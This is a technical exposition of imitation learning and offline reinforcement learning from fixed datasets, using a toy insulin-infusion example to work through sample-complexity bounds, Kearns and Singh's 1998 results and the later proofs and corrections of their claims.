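# Imitation learning from a fixed dataset: avoiding unsafe exploration, and how much data the guarantees require

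## Learning from recorded data when trying things out is dangerous

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns a task from records of an expert who already performs it well. In reinforcement learning, which is better known, the agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. It must therefore explore, which means sometimes taking actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. An agent that imitates from a fixed dataset takes no actions while it learns, so it can do no damage during that time. But the dataset must already contain everything the agent needs, and most of the theory concerns how much data, and what kind, is enough.

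In an intensive care unit, staff adjust a patient's insulin infusion as new glucose readings arrive. An agent that learned this by exploring would have to give some patients too much insulin and others too little to see what happens. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, consider such risks unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Medical researchers therefore mostly use offline reinforcement learning, a relative of imitation learning that trains on historical records and also uses rewards. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 such healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested the trained system in a prospective trial on people, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 had judged it on historical data alone.

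The same difficulty arises with machines. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) proposed replacing exploration with demonstrations, warning that an exploring agent might crash a helicopter or blow up a chemical plant. Sometimes the harm is only financial, such as a repair bill or a plant that stops covering its expenses. But Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, also identify a mathematical problem. The guarantees of most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if a helicopter can crash. In their simulated terrain, an agent could descend any cliff but could not climb a step of more than one unit. An agent using a standard exploration method, which rewards it for uncovering unknown ground, got trapped in places it could not leave. A second agent,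 restricted to moves it could eventually undo, mapped the whole region open to it.

### The environment as a Markov decision process

Nearly all the theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a probability distribution over starting states. The MDP is finite when it has finitely many states and actions, and S and A are the numbers of each. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state.

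The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real records satisfy it only roughly. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026), a study of steroid treatment, lists this among its limitations, since earlier treatment and the clinicians' own judgement may be missing from the recorded state. Researchers also choose how to divide records into time steps, and this choice can distort the order of events. Frost and colleagues divided insulin records into fixed time intervals. When a glucose reading and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell into the same interval, the division reversed their apparent order in more than 70 per cent of cases.

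The numerical examples throughout use one small environment, in which a controller adjusts an insulin infusion. Each state combines one of 20 blood glucose bands with one of 5 infusion rates, so there are S = 100 states. The controller has A = 4 actions (stop, lower, hold and raise), which gives 400 state-action pairs. An episode lasts H = 50 steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the permitted probability of failure is δ = 0.05. The mixing time, which measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades, is t_mix = 10 for every policy that supplies data.

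There are three common ways to add up reward:

- Per episode, the value of a policy π is the expected total over H steps, J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]. In the example it lies between 0 and 50.
- With discounting, the process has no fixed end, and a reward that arrives i steps from now counts γⁱ times its size, where γ is a number below 1. The value from state s is V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], which is at most 1/(1 − γ).
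- The long-run average μ is the expected reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit. It lies between 0 and 1.

Smith, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning*, use the identity that μ equals (1 − γ) times the average of V(s), weighted by each state's long-run frequency. This holds because an agent whose state already follows the long-run frequencies has an expected reward of μ at every step, so its expected discounted total is μ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = μ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.98 and μ = 0.8, the average discounted value is 40 out of a possible 50.

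One can also replace a discounted problem with a finite episode. Abbeel and Ng give the length that keeps the error within ε as ⌈log_γ(ε(1 − γ)/R_max)⌉, where R_max is the largest reward. People often call 1/(1 − γ) the "effective horizon", which is 50 steps for γ = 0.98, but stopping there would lose a good deal of the total reward. Limiting the loss to 1 per cent of the maximum total (ε = 0.5 when R_max = 1) takes 228 steps.

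An imitating agent usually sees no rewards. Rewards are used only to measure its suboptimality, which is the expert's expected reward minus the agent's. Since the reward function is unknown, a useful theorem has to hold for every reward function within the stated range.

### What the learner has to work with

| What the learner has | Strict batch? |
|---|---|
| Expert data only | Yes |
| Expert data and supplementary data | Yes |
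| Expert data and an exact model of the environment | No, although learning needs no real actions |
| Live access to the environment, or to the expert for questions | No |

In the strict batch setting, the learner has only data recorded beforehand. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) defines the most restricted form of this setting, in which the learner has demonstrations but no rewards, no knowledge of how the environment responds and no further interaction. The oldest method for this case is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. Its known weakness is compounding error, in which one mistake leads to states the expert never showed and loss grows with episode length.

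Supplementary data can help in states the expert never visited, because it can show how the environment responds there. It consists of recorded transitions (a state, an action and the state that came next) from policies other than the expert's, often worse ones. Smith and colleagues add such a set to the expert data. Other methods also use what is known about the extra data's safety or performance. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses examples of risky behaviour that the agent should avoid. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that demonstrations that are both safe and high-performing often cost too much to collect, and instead combines a set that follows the safety guidelines but may perform poorly with one that performs well but may break them.

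Smith and colleagues require supplementary data from a policy that visits every state-action pair with at least some long-run frequency p_min greater than zero. With 400 pairs, p_min can be no larger than 1/400, so even a policy that visited all pairs equally often would reach a given pair once in eight episodes on average. These pairs include stopping the insulin of a patient whose glucose is already very high. If that is dangerous, the data collector must take the risk that the learner avoids, unless the records come from a simulator or from past accidents. The same theorem also assumes that the collecting policy can return from every state to every other, which Moldovan and Abbeel thought rarely holds in practice.

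A learner can also be given an exact model of the environment. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) study a learner that has the expert's trajectories, the true transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states. This suits a robot with a very accurate simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. It falls outside the strict batch setting because the model contains information that the dataset does not. A model that the learner estimates from its dataset would be within the batch setting, but it could contain errors.

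With live access, the learner can act and observe the result, or ask the expert what to do in a state it has just reached. Many well-known imitation methods require the learner to act and observe. As Jarrett and colleagues explain, classic inverse reinforcement learning repeatedly guesses a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour and solves the resulting reinforcement learning problem. Adversarial methods train a second program to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, which requires fresh samples of the learner's behaviour. One can adapt either kind of method to fixed data, but then every round depends on an estimate of how an untried policy would behave.

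A strictly offline method must also choose the algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate, without interacting with the environment. Smith and colleagues object that in most earlier work on offline methods, researchers chose these settings by running candidate policies in the real test environment, which is the interaction the methods were supposed to avoid.

### What a sample-complexity guarantee states

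Sample complexity is the amount of data sufficient, or necessary, for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows a failure probability of δ because data are random, and no method can rule out an unrepresentative dataset.

For a simple example, suppose we want to estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent samples, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) flips are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 flips, and halving ε multiplies the number by four. This is an upper bound on the data needed. It guarantees that taking the average of that many flips works for any coin, but does not rule out that 100 flips would also be enough.

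A lower bound applies to every method. For the coin, any method needs at least some constant times 1/ε² flips to succeed on every coin, because with fewer flips, two coins whose chances differ by a little more than 2ε produce records that are too hard to tell apart. Lower bounds in imitation learning are proved in a similar way, using environments designed so that the dataset leaves out something important, such as the expert's action in a state that no recorded trajectory reached. These bounds concern the hardest cases, so learning for a given hospital or robot may be much easier. When the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, they determine how much data the worst case needs, up to a constant factor.

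Many theorems leave out that constant. Without it, a formula can be used to compare cases, such as episodes of one length and episodes twice as long, but not to calculate how many demonstrations are needed.

Some theorems, including the main ones of Rajaraman and colleagues, bound the average error over all possible datasets, so they have no δ. If the error cannot be negative, Markov's inequality shows that an average error of x implies an error of at most x/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this bound is 20 times the average error, and a direct proof usually gives a tighter bound.

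### Total variation distance and mixing time

Comparing a learner with an expert requires a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Once the policy is fixed, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Shantanam (2010), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms*, has a chain with two states that is easy to follow by hand. From state 1 it always moves to state 2; from state 2 it stays or goes back to state 1 with probability 1/2 each. In the long run it spends 1/3 of its time in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2. Start it in state 1:

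| Step | Probability of state 1 | Probability of state 2 | Total variation distance from the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/12 |

The distance halves at every step. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distance is below a fixed threshold, even from the worst starting state. Smith and colleagues set the threshold at 1/4, which gives this chain a mixing time of 2.

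Other texts use other thresholds. The lecture notes *Introduction to Markov Chains* use 1/(2e), about 0.18, which also gives a mixing time of 2 in the insulin example. The choice of threshold makes a difference in slower chains. For example, a process that switches between two states with probability 0.034 at each step, or about once in 29 steps, has a mixing time of 10 with the insulin example's threshold of 1/4, and 15 with 1/(2e).

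Total variation distance matters for safety because it limits how much the probability of any event, including a dangerous one, can differ between learner and expert. Suppose their long-run distributions over state-action pairs are within ε = 0.01, and the expert never enters a certain dangerous state. Then the learner spends at most 1 per cent of its steps there, and its average reward per step is at most 0.01 below the expert's, for any reward between 0 and 1. In episodes of 50 steps, 1 per cent is an average of one step in every two episodes, and whether a hospital could accept that depends on what the state is.

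### Trajectories and transitions, episodes and steps

Papers on imitation learning use different units for data and error. Rajaraman and colleagues count expert trajectories and measure suboptimality per episode, while Smith and colleagues count single transitions and measure it per step. If each episode has H steps, n trajectories contain N = nH transitions, and the error per step is the error per episode divided by H. In the example, 1,000 trajectories contain 50,000 transitions, and a loss of 5 per episode is a loss of 0.1 per step.

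Converting from episodes to steps can also change the form of a bound. Let C stand for everything in the bound that does not depend on the amount of data, and let N = nH be the total number of steps. An error of C/n per episode becomes C/(nH) = C/N per step, which has the same form. But an error of C/√n per episode becomes C/√(NH) per step, with an additional H under the root. For example, with C = 100, n = 400 and H = 50, the error is 100/√400 = 5 per episode. N is then 20,000, so the error per step is 100/√(20,000 × 50) = 0.1, which is the same loss. Bounds from two papers need to be in the same units before one can compare how they depend on episode length.

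The conversion makes the units agree, but the average reward over a 50-step episode can still differ from the long-run average. For example, the slow chain above, with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other, averages 0.5 per step in the long run. If it starts in the rewarding state, it averages about 0.64 per step over the first 50 steps, because the effect of the starting state fades slowly. Consecutive transitions also resemble each other, so 50 transitions from one trajectory generally contain less information about the long run than 50 independent draws. Accordingly, the number of expert transitions required in Smith and colleagues' theorem grows with the expert's mixing time.

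## 1998: Kearns and Singh on learning from a fixed exploration policy

Guarantees for learning from a fixed set of transitions go back to *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, a paper by Kearns and Singh at the 1998 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Kearns and Singh asked how much experience an agent needs before its policy is close to optimal. Their agent sees a reward at every step and tries to maximise the discounted total, without an expert or demonstrations. The paper matters for imitation because its data come from a fixed policy that the learner cannot influence, so all the data could be recorded beforehand. Smith and colleagues later used this by turning an expert's records into an artificial reward and applying one of the 1998 algorithms.

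In the same year, Kearns and Singh presented another algorithm, E³, in a paper whose journal version is *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Unlike the agent in the NIPS paper, an agent running E³ can decide where to explore as it goes along.

### Separating the data from the algorithm

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method. For every state s and action a, it stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Before 1998, theorists knew that these estimates converge to the right values if the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often, but they knew little about how accurate the estimates are after a finite number of tries.

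Researchers also disagreed about whether an agent should learn a model first. Direct methods such as Q-learning never estimate the transition probabilities, while indirect, or model-based, methods estimate them and then compute a policy from the estimate. Supporters of direct methods argued that an accurate model takes more experience to learn than a good policy. Supporters of models replied that a model allows unlimited computation without new data, and that it can be reused for tasks with different rewards.

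A fair comparison of the two requires knowing whether a poor result comes from the algorithm or the data. If the data-collecting policy hardly ever tried an important action, no algorithm could have learned much about it. Kearns and Singh therefore wanted a bound with two factors, one that depends only on the data-collecting policy and one only on the learning algorithm.

They used parallel sampling for this. One call to the parallel sampler returns a random next state for every state-action pair, drawn from the true probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Each call therefore produces S × A transitions, or 400 in the insulin example. Kearns and Singh describe it as an idealised exploration policy that visits every pair in turn without repeating or missing one. They admit that perhaps no real policy comes close, since some states can be very hard to reach. The transitions from one call usually do not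 form a path that an agent could follow.

Later work uses a closely related idea called a generative model, a simulator that the learner can query at any state-action pair. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) credit Kearns and Singh with introducing the framework. In the university lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson calls it the most favourable way of collecting data, and so a baseline for what is statistically possible.

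### The two algorithms

Both algorithms imitate value iteration, a method for computing the best policy when the transition probabilities are known. Value iteration starts with Q₀(s, a) = 0 for every pair and repeats the update

Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and Vₖ(s′) is the largest of the values Qₖ(s′, a′) over the actions a′. Each update takes one more step of future reward into account. A learner does not know P, so it has to replace the sum with something it can calculate from samples.

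Phased Q-learning replaces it with an average over fresh samples:

1. Set all estimates to zero.
2. Make m calls to the parallel sampler, which gives m next states for each pair.
3. For each pair, average the current estimated values of its m next states, multiply by γ and add the reward. The result is the new estimate for that pair.
4. Discard the samples and go back to step 2, until K phases are complete.
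5. In each state, choose the action with the highest final estimate. This is called the greedy policy.

The procedure uses K × m × S × A transitions. Ordinary Q-learning instead updates its table after every transition. Kearns and Singh chose the phased form because it is slightly easier to analyse. They state without proof that all their results extend to ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/t, where t is the number of times the agent has tried a given state-action pair.

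The model-based algorithm makes its m calls only once. It estimates P(s′ | s, a) as the share of the m next states that were s′, and runs K rounds of value iteration on this estimated model. It also ends with the greedy policy. Because later rounds reuse the same samples, the algorithm uses m × S × A transitions in total.

A smaller version of the insulin problem shows one phase of phased Q-learning. Suppose there are only two states, glucose in range and glucose high, and two actions, hold and raise. The reward is 1 in range and 0 when glucose is high, γ is 0.9, and each phase makes m = 4 calls. In the first phase all estimated values are still zero, so the new estimates are simply the rewards. The state "in range" now has an estimated value of 1 and "high" a value of 0. In the second phase, the average value of the four next states is therefore the share of them that are in range:

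| State and action | True chance that the next state is in range | In range, out of 4 samples | New estimate | Exact value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In range, hold | 0.8 | 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.675 | 1.72 |
| In range, raise | 0.5 | 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 1.45 | 1.45 |
| High, hold | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 0.18 |
| High, raise | 0.7 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.63 |

The greedy policy after this phase is to hold when glucose is in range and raise when it is high. This is already the best policy, although the estimates are far from the true long-run values of 8.02 for "in range" and 6.92 for "high". A third phase would draw 16 new transitions and use 1.675 and 0.675 as the values of the two states. The model-based algorithm would instead keep iterating on the 16 transitions it had until the values settled at 7.75 and 6.75, which lead to the same policy.

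Four samples per pair are too few to rely on, because in about 9 per cent of cases this second phase would rank raising above holding for a patient whose glucose is in range.

### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the number of calls to the parallel sampler needed for the final policy's expected discounted reward to be within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. O(·) means "at most a constant times".

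| Algorithm | Sufficient number of calls |
|---|---|
| Model-based | O((1/ε²)(log(S/δ) + log log(1/ε))) |
| Phased Q-learning | O((log(1/ε)/ε²)(log(S/δ) + log log(1/ε))) |

Multiplying either bound by S × A gives the total number of transitions. With ε, δ and the number of actions fixed, this total grows as S log S, so doubling the number of states slightly more than doubles the data. The two bounds differ only by a factor of log(1/ε), and Kearns and Singh concluded that neither approach has a significant advantage. Their logarithm omits the number of actions, though the proof has to cover every state-action pair. Smith and colleagues, who worked through the proof for phased Q-learning, include an additional log A.

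Under this bound, each state-action pair gets only on the order of log S samples, so the estimated model gives probability zero to nearly all next states when S is large. Kearns and Singh call it a terrible approximation to the true probabilities, yet it is good enough to find a near-optimal policy. A model can therefore be useful without being accurate, contrary to what supporters of direct methods had assumed.

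Suppose an action leads to each of 10,000 states with equal probability, and the learner has 100 samples of it. The estimated distribution covers at most 100 states, whose true combined probability is at most 1 per cent, so its total variation distance from the true distribution is at least 0.99. But value iteration uses this distribution only to compute the average value of the next state. For values fixed before sampling, the standard error of that average is at most 5 per cent of their range, however many states there are.

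Jamieson calculates that estimating every next-state distribution accurately takes on the order of S samples per state-action pair, or S²A in total. The resulting model can predict the value of every policy at once, which is more than a learner needs to find one good policy.

Kearns and Singh also claim, without giving details, that the same data can serve L different reward functions if the sample size increases by a factor of order log L. The reward functions must be specified before anyone sees the data, because one chosen afterwards could happen to exploit chance features of the sample.

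### The idea of the proof

For lack of space, Kearns and Singh give only the main steps of the proof. For phased Q-learning, the first step is to choose m so large that every average the algorithm calculates is within some small τ of the true expectation. In symbols,

| (1/m) Σ V̂ₖ(s′ᵢ) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂ₖ(s′) | ≤ τ

for every pair and every phase, where V̂ₖ is the current estimated value function and s′₁, …, s′ₘ are the sampled next states. For one pair in one phase, this is the coin-flipping problem again, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary m. It applies because the algorithm fixes V̂ₖ before it draws the new samples. To cover all S × A × K cases at once, one allows each a failure probability of δ/(SAK). This is cheap, since the failure probability enters Hoeffding's inequality only through a logarithm.

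The second step follows the errors from phase to phase. Let Δₖ be the largest difference between the algorithm's estimate and exact value iteration after k rounds. A new estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The average may be off by τ, and the values being averaged may already be off by Δₖ. Both errors shrink by the factor γ, so

Δₖ₊₁ ≤ γτ + γΔₖ.

In the two-state example, the first phase is exact, so Δ₁ = 0. The averages in the second phase are off by at most 0.05, and the largest error in the table is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Since Δ₀ = 0, repeating the inequality bounds the accumulated sampling error after any number of phases: Δₖ ≤ τ(γ + γ² + …) ≤ τγ/(1 − γ).

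Exact value iteration also stops short of the true optimum. Kearns and Singh give the remaining error after k rounds as γᵏ, but for rewards up to 1 and values that start at zero, the correct bound is γᵏ/(1 − γ), as Smith and colleagues state. In the two-state example, the value of holding in range is 1.72 after two rounds, while the true value is 8.02. The difference of 6.3 exceeds γ² = 0.81 but is within the correct bound of 0.81/0.1 = 8.1. The theorem still holds, because a few more phases make up for the mistake.

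The last step converts errors in the estimates into lost reward. The greedy policy picks a wrong action only if the algorithm underestimates the best action, overestimates another, or both. One wrong choice can therefore cost at most twice the largest error in the estimates. The policy may make such a choice at every step, and discounting turns this into a factor of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With the correction, the total loss after K phases is at most

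(2/(1 − γ)) × (τγ + γᴷ)/(1 − γ).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for K and τ gives the number of phases and, through Hoeffding's inequality, the number of calls per phase.

The proof for the model-based algorithm needs a different first step because the algorithm uses the same samples in every round. Its estimated values depend on those samples, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them directly. Kearns and Singh instead apply the inequality to the values that exact value iteration would produce on the true MDP. The algorithm does not compute these values, but they do not depend on the data, and the rest of the argument holds. According to *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm*, a later planning paper that Kearns co-wrote, *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates* was the first to combine such statistical arguments with the equations of value iteration.

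### What the bound hides by fixing γ

Theorem 1 treats the discount factor γ as a constant, so γ does not appear in it. But the loss formula has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, so τ must be about ε(1 − γ)². Values range up to 1/(1 − γ), and Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of samples proportional to (range/τ)², or 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε²). The number of phases contributes roughly another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Agarwal and colleagues accordingly list phased Q-learning with a total of SA/((1 − γ)⁷ε²) transitions, omitting logarithms and a further constant.

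In the insulin example with γ = 0.98, if we accept a loss of ε = 5 out of a possible 50, divided equally between sampling error and stopping early, the formulas require 377 phases and averages accurate to about 0.0005. Hoeffding's inequality gives 75 billion calls per phase, for a total of about 10¹⁶ transitions. This is only an upper bound from a simple proof, so it doesn't indicate how many records a hospital should collect.

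Using a better analysis, Agarwal and colleagues later proved that the model-based approach needs only SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions, again up to logarithms and a constant. For ε up to 1, no algorithm can improve on this rate. Lowering the power of 1/(1 − γ) from seven to three reduces the insulin figure by a factor of 50⁴, or about six million. They also list a refined direct method with the third power, so Kearns and Singh's finding that the two approaches need similar amounts of data still holds for the best methods of each kind.

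### Data from a real exploration policy

All of this assumes parallel sampling, but real records come from a policy that moves from one state to the next. In Section 6, Kearns and Singh sketch how to replace the sampler with any fixed exploration policy, possibly a random one, that forms an ergodic Markov chain, meaning that it settles into visiting states with the same long-run frequencies wherever it starts. They describe the policy by its mixing time t_mix and minimum visit probability p_min.

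Kearns and Singh's central claim is that the number of steps needed to simulate one call to the parallel sampler, with high probability, is polynomial in t_mix/p_min. They call this "not difficult to show" and explain the intuition. Every t_mix steps, the policy's current state and action are an almost independent draw from the long-run frequencies, and each draw has a probability of at least p_min of being any particular state-action pair. Once every pair has come up, the learner has the equivalent of one call. They infer a version of Theorem 1 for any such policy, with the bound multiplied by a factor polynomial in t_mix/p_min. They defer the formal statements and proofs of both results to a longer version of the paper. In 2023 Smith and colleagues still described the claim as unproven, and offered a proof.

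For the insulin example, suppose the exploration policy visits all 400 pairs equally often, which is the best case, and treat draws ten steps apart as independent. Collecting every pair then takes 400 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/400), or about 2,630 draws on average. That is 26,300 steps, or 526 episodes, for a single call, and the simulation uses only 400 of those transitions. If the policy visits one pair ten times less often, that pair alone takes an average of 4,000 draws, or 40,000 steps, to appear.

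"Polynomial" doesn't specify the degree or the constants. In the best case t_mix/p_min is 4,000, and the 26,300 steps are about 6.6 times that. But the claim would also be true if a call took 4,000² = 16 million steps.

The intuition also has a gap. Kearns and Singh define the mixing time as the time needed to come within a small, constant distance of the long-run frequencies. If that constant is larger than p_min, the rarest pair can have probability zero after t_mix steps, even though its long-run frequency is positive. A proof must therefore leave more time between draws when p_min is smaller. Smith and colleagues do this, which adds only a factor logarithmic in 1/p_min.

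### Deleting the pairs the policy rarely visits

If the exploration policy never takes some action in some state, as when clinicians avoid a dangerous one, p_min is zero and the bound is infinite. For such cases Kearns and Singh propose a second result, which they consider better. They choose a threshold α and delete from the MDP every state-action pair whose long-run frequency is below α. The learner can then approach the best policy in the reduced MDP, with t_mix/α replacing t_mix/p_min in the bound. The algorithm must first find and remove the rare pairs, a step they call a minor detail. They do not prove this result in the paper either.

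The guarantee is now weaker because it compares the learned policy only with policies that use the remaining pairs, and the best of these may be much worse than the best policy overall. In return, the learner never recommends an action for which it has almost no evidence. If clinicians never stopped the insulin of a patient with very high glucose, the learned policy will not do so either. Frequencies add up to 1, so at most 1/α pairs can remain. With α = 1/100, that is at most 100 of the 400 pairs in the insulin example. As more data arrive, one can lower α and bring back more pairs, so that the reduced MDP approaches the full one.

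Kearns and Singh do not say what the agent should do in a state where the learner has deleted every action. Suppose α = 1/100 and an action with a frequency of exactly 1/100 always leads to a state that the policy reaches in no other way. If the policy chooses equally among four actions there, each has a frequency of 1/400, so the learner deletes them all but keeps the action that leads into the state. A full proof would have to define what happens in this case, perhaps by ending the episode or by also deleting the action that leads in.

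The paper concerns exploration policies, but the reduced MDP could also be built from a deterministic expert's data. Such an expert takes only one action in each state, so every state that remains after the deletion would have exactly one action. The reduced MDP would then allow only the expert's own policy, whatever the reward. The learner would copy the expert in states the expert visits often enough and would have no action to take elsewhere.

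## 2000 to 2023: which of the 1998 claims have been proved

Kearns and Singh sketched a proof of Theorem 1 and gave no proof of their other claims. The four that matter most for learning from recorded data now stand as follows:

| 1998 claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1: both algorithms find a near-optimal policy from parallel samples | Proved |
| All results extend to ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/t | False in general, though other learning rates work |
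| Any ergodic exploration policy can simulate the parallel sampler, at a cost polynomial in t_mix/p_min | Proved |
| After deleting rarely visited pairs, the learner approaches the best policy that remains | No known proof |

### Theorem 1

Akavia (2000) wrote out a proof for both algorithms that broadly follows the 1998 sketch, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the final project for one of Yishay Mansour's courses at Tel Aviv University. The bounds include the number of actions, which the 1998 formulas omit, and match those formulas if that number is constant. The proof also corrects the 1998 mistake about the error from stopping early.

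In one step of the proof, Akavia wrongly assumes that estimates within ε of the true values produce a policy within ε of the best one. Suppose an agent always stays in the same state and chooses at each step between rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The values of the two actions differ by only 0.1, so errors of slightly more than 0.05 can make the worse action look better. The greedy policy then loses 0.1 at every step, which adds up to 5 when γ = 0.98.

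Requiring estimates accurate to ε(1 − γ)/2 would repair the proof. The number of samples per phase in Akavia's count then grows as 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) instead of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), or 10,000 times as many samples for γ = 0.98. Theorem 1 still holds because it treats γ as a constant.

Smith and colleagues later proved the phased Q-learning half without this gap. Their Lemma 1 bounds the error of the estimates and Lemma 2 bounds the lost reward. Lemma 3 then gives the data needed for a loss of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For K phases, the number of calls per phase must be at least

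m = 2γ² ln(2KSA/δ) / ((1 − γ)² (ε(1 − γ)² − 2γᴷ)²).

The earlier figure of 75 billion calls per phase for the insulin example comes from this formula. The formula applies only if K is large enough that ε(1 − γ)² exceeds 2γᴷ, which takes at least 342 phases in the example.

Lemma 3 also confirms, for phased Q-learning, the 1998 remark that the same data can be used for L reward functions chosen in advance. Dividing the permitted failure probability equally among them replaces δ with δ/L. For 100 reward functions, this raises the logarithm from 15.6 to 20.2 and the amount of data required by 30 per cent.

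For the model-based half, researchers have moved on to finding the smallest amount of data that is enough. Agarwal and colleagues proved the optimal rate for ε up to √(1/(1 − γ)), or about 7.1 when γ = 0.98, according to Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application*. Adding some randomness to the algorithm extends the optimal rate to every ε.

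Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also offer a simpler proof. One sampled next state for every pair at every time step makes up a small environment without randomness, which they call a world. One can assemble a huge number of worlds from the same samples, and planning on the estimated model amounts to averaging over nearly all of them. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent variables then bounds the error. Up to logarithmic factors, the resulting bound is

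SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) × (log(1/δ) + SAε).

The bound from the simpler proof matches the best possible rate only when δ is extremely small. In the insulin example with ε = 5 and δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3 and SAε is 2,000, so the bound requires several hundred times more data than the optimal rate.

### Ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/t

After each transition from s to s′, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate part of the way towards a new target:

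Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

where the maximum is over the actions a′. The learning rate α, also called the step size, determines how far the estimate moves. With α = 1/t at the t-th update of a pair, the estimate is the plain average of all targets so far. This is a sensible way to average out random next states, but the early targets contain early estimates, which are usually far too low. The average never discards them.

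The problem appears even without any randomness. Take one state with one action that pays a reward of 1 and returns to the same state. With γ = 0.98, its true value is 50. If the estimate starts at zero, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.02α. After a million updates at the rate 1/t, the estimate has reached only about 12.5. Other learning rates do much better:

| Learning rate at update t | Updates until the error falls from 50 to 5 |
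|---|---|
| 1 (exact value iteration) | 114 |
| 1/(1 + 0.02t) | 450 |
| 1/t^0.75 | about 770,000 |
| 1/t | more than 10⁴⁹ |

A constant rate of 1 is fastest here only because nothing is random. If the next states were random, each estimate would depend on a single sample.

Such errors can also lead to a bad policy. Suppose an agent must choose between a single reward of 1 and a move that gives no immediate reward but leads to a state that gives 0.03 per step forever. The move is better, since it is worth 0.98 × 0.03 × 50 = 1.47. But the learner values the single reward correctly after one update, while its estimate for the move rises very slowly. With a learning rate of 1/t, it keeps choosing the single reward until about the 10²⁵th update of each state-action pair.

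Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved this in general in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*. With a learning rate of 1/t, their bound on convergence time grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and they give a simple example where this growth is unavoidable. With a rate of 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, the bound grows only polynomially.

Kearns and Singh's Theorem 1 fails for every γ above 1/2, even as a statement about ε alone. They held γ constant, so exponential growth in 1/(1 − γ) would not by itself contradict the theorem, but the growth in 1/ε does. If the steady income is better than the single reward by a small amount ε, the number of updates needed to discover this grows as (1/ε) to the power 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.98 that is the fiftieth power, whereas Theorem 1 has the second power and a logarithm.

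A small change to the learning rate fixes this. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) analyses Q-learning with parallel samples and obtains polynomial bounds for a linearly rescaled rate, such as the 1/(1 + 0.02t) in the table. It also describes a hard problem in which the number of iterations should grow as 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), and its simulations support this prediction.

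### Simulating the parallel sampler

The claim most relevant to recorded data is that a single fixed policy can stand in for the parallel sampler. Smith and colleagues prove it as Lemma 4, which makes the 1998 intuition of almost independent draws precise:

1. A standard result on Markov chains says that after k × t_mix steps, the total variation distance from the long-run distribution is at most 1/2ᵏ, whatever the starting state. After T = t_mix × log₂(2/p_min) steps, it is therefore at most p_min/2.
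2. Record one state-action pair every T steps. In the long run, a given pair has a probability of at least p_min. The distribution at the moment of recording can differ from this by at most p_min/2, so each draw produces the pair with a probability of at least p_min/2, whatever the earlier draws were.
3. The probability that N draws all miss the pair is at most (1 − p_min/2)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−N p_min/2).
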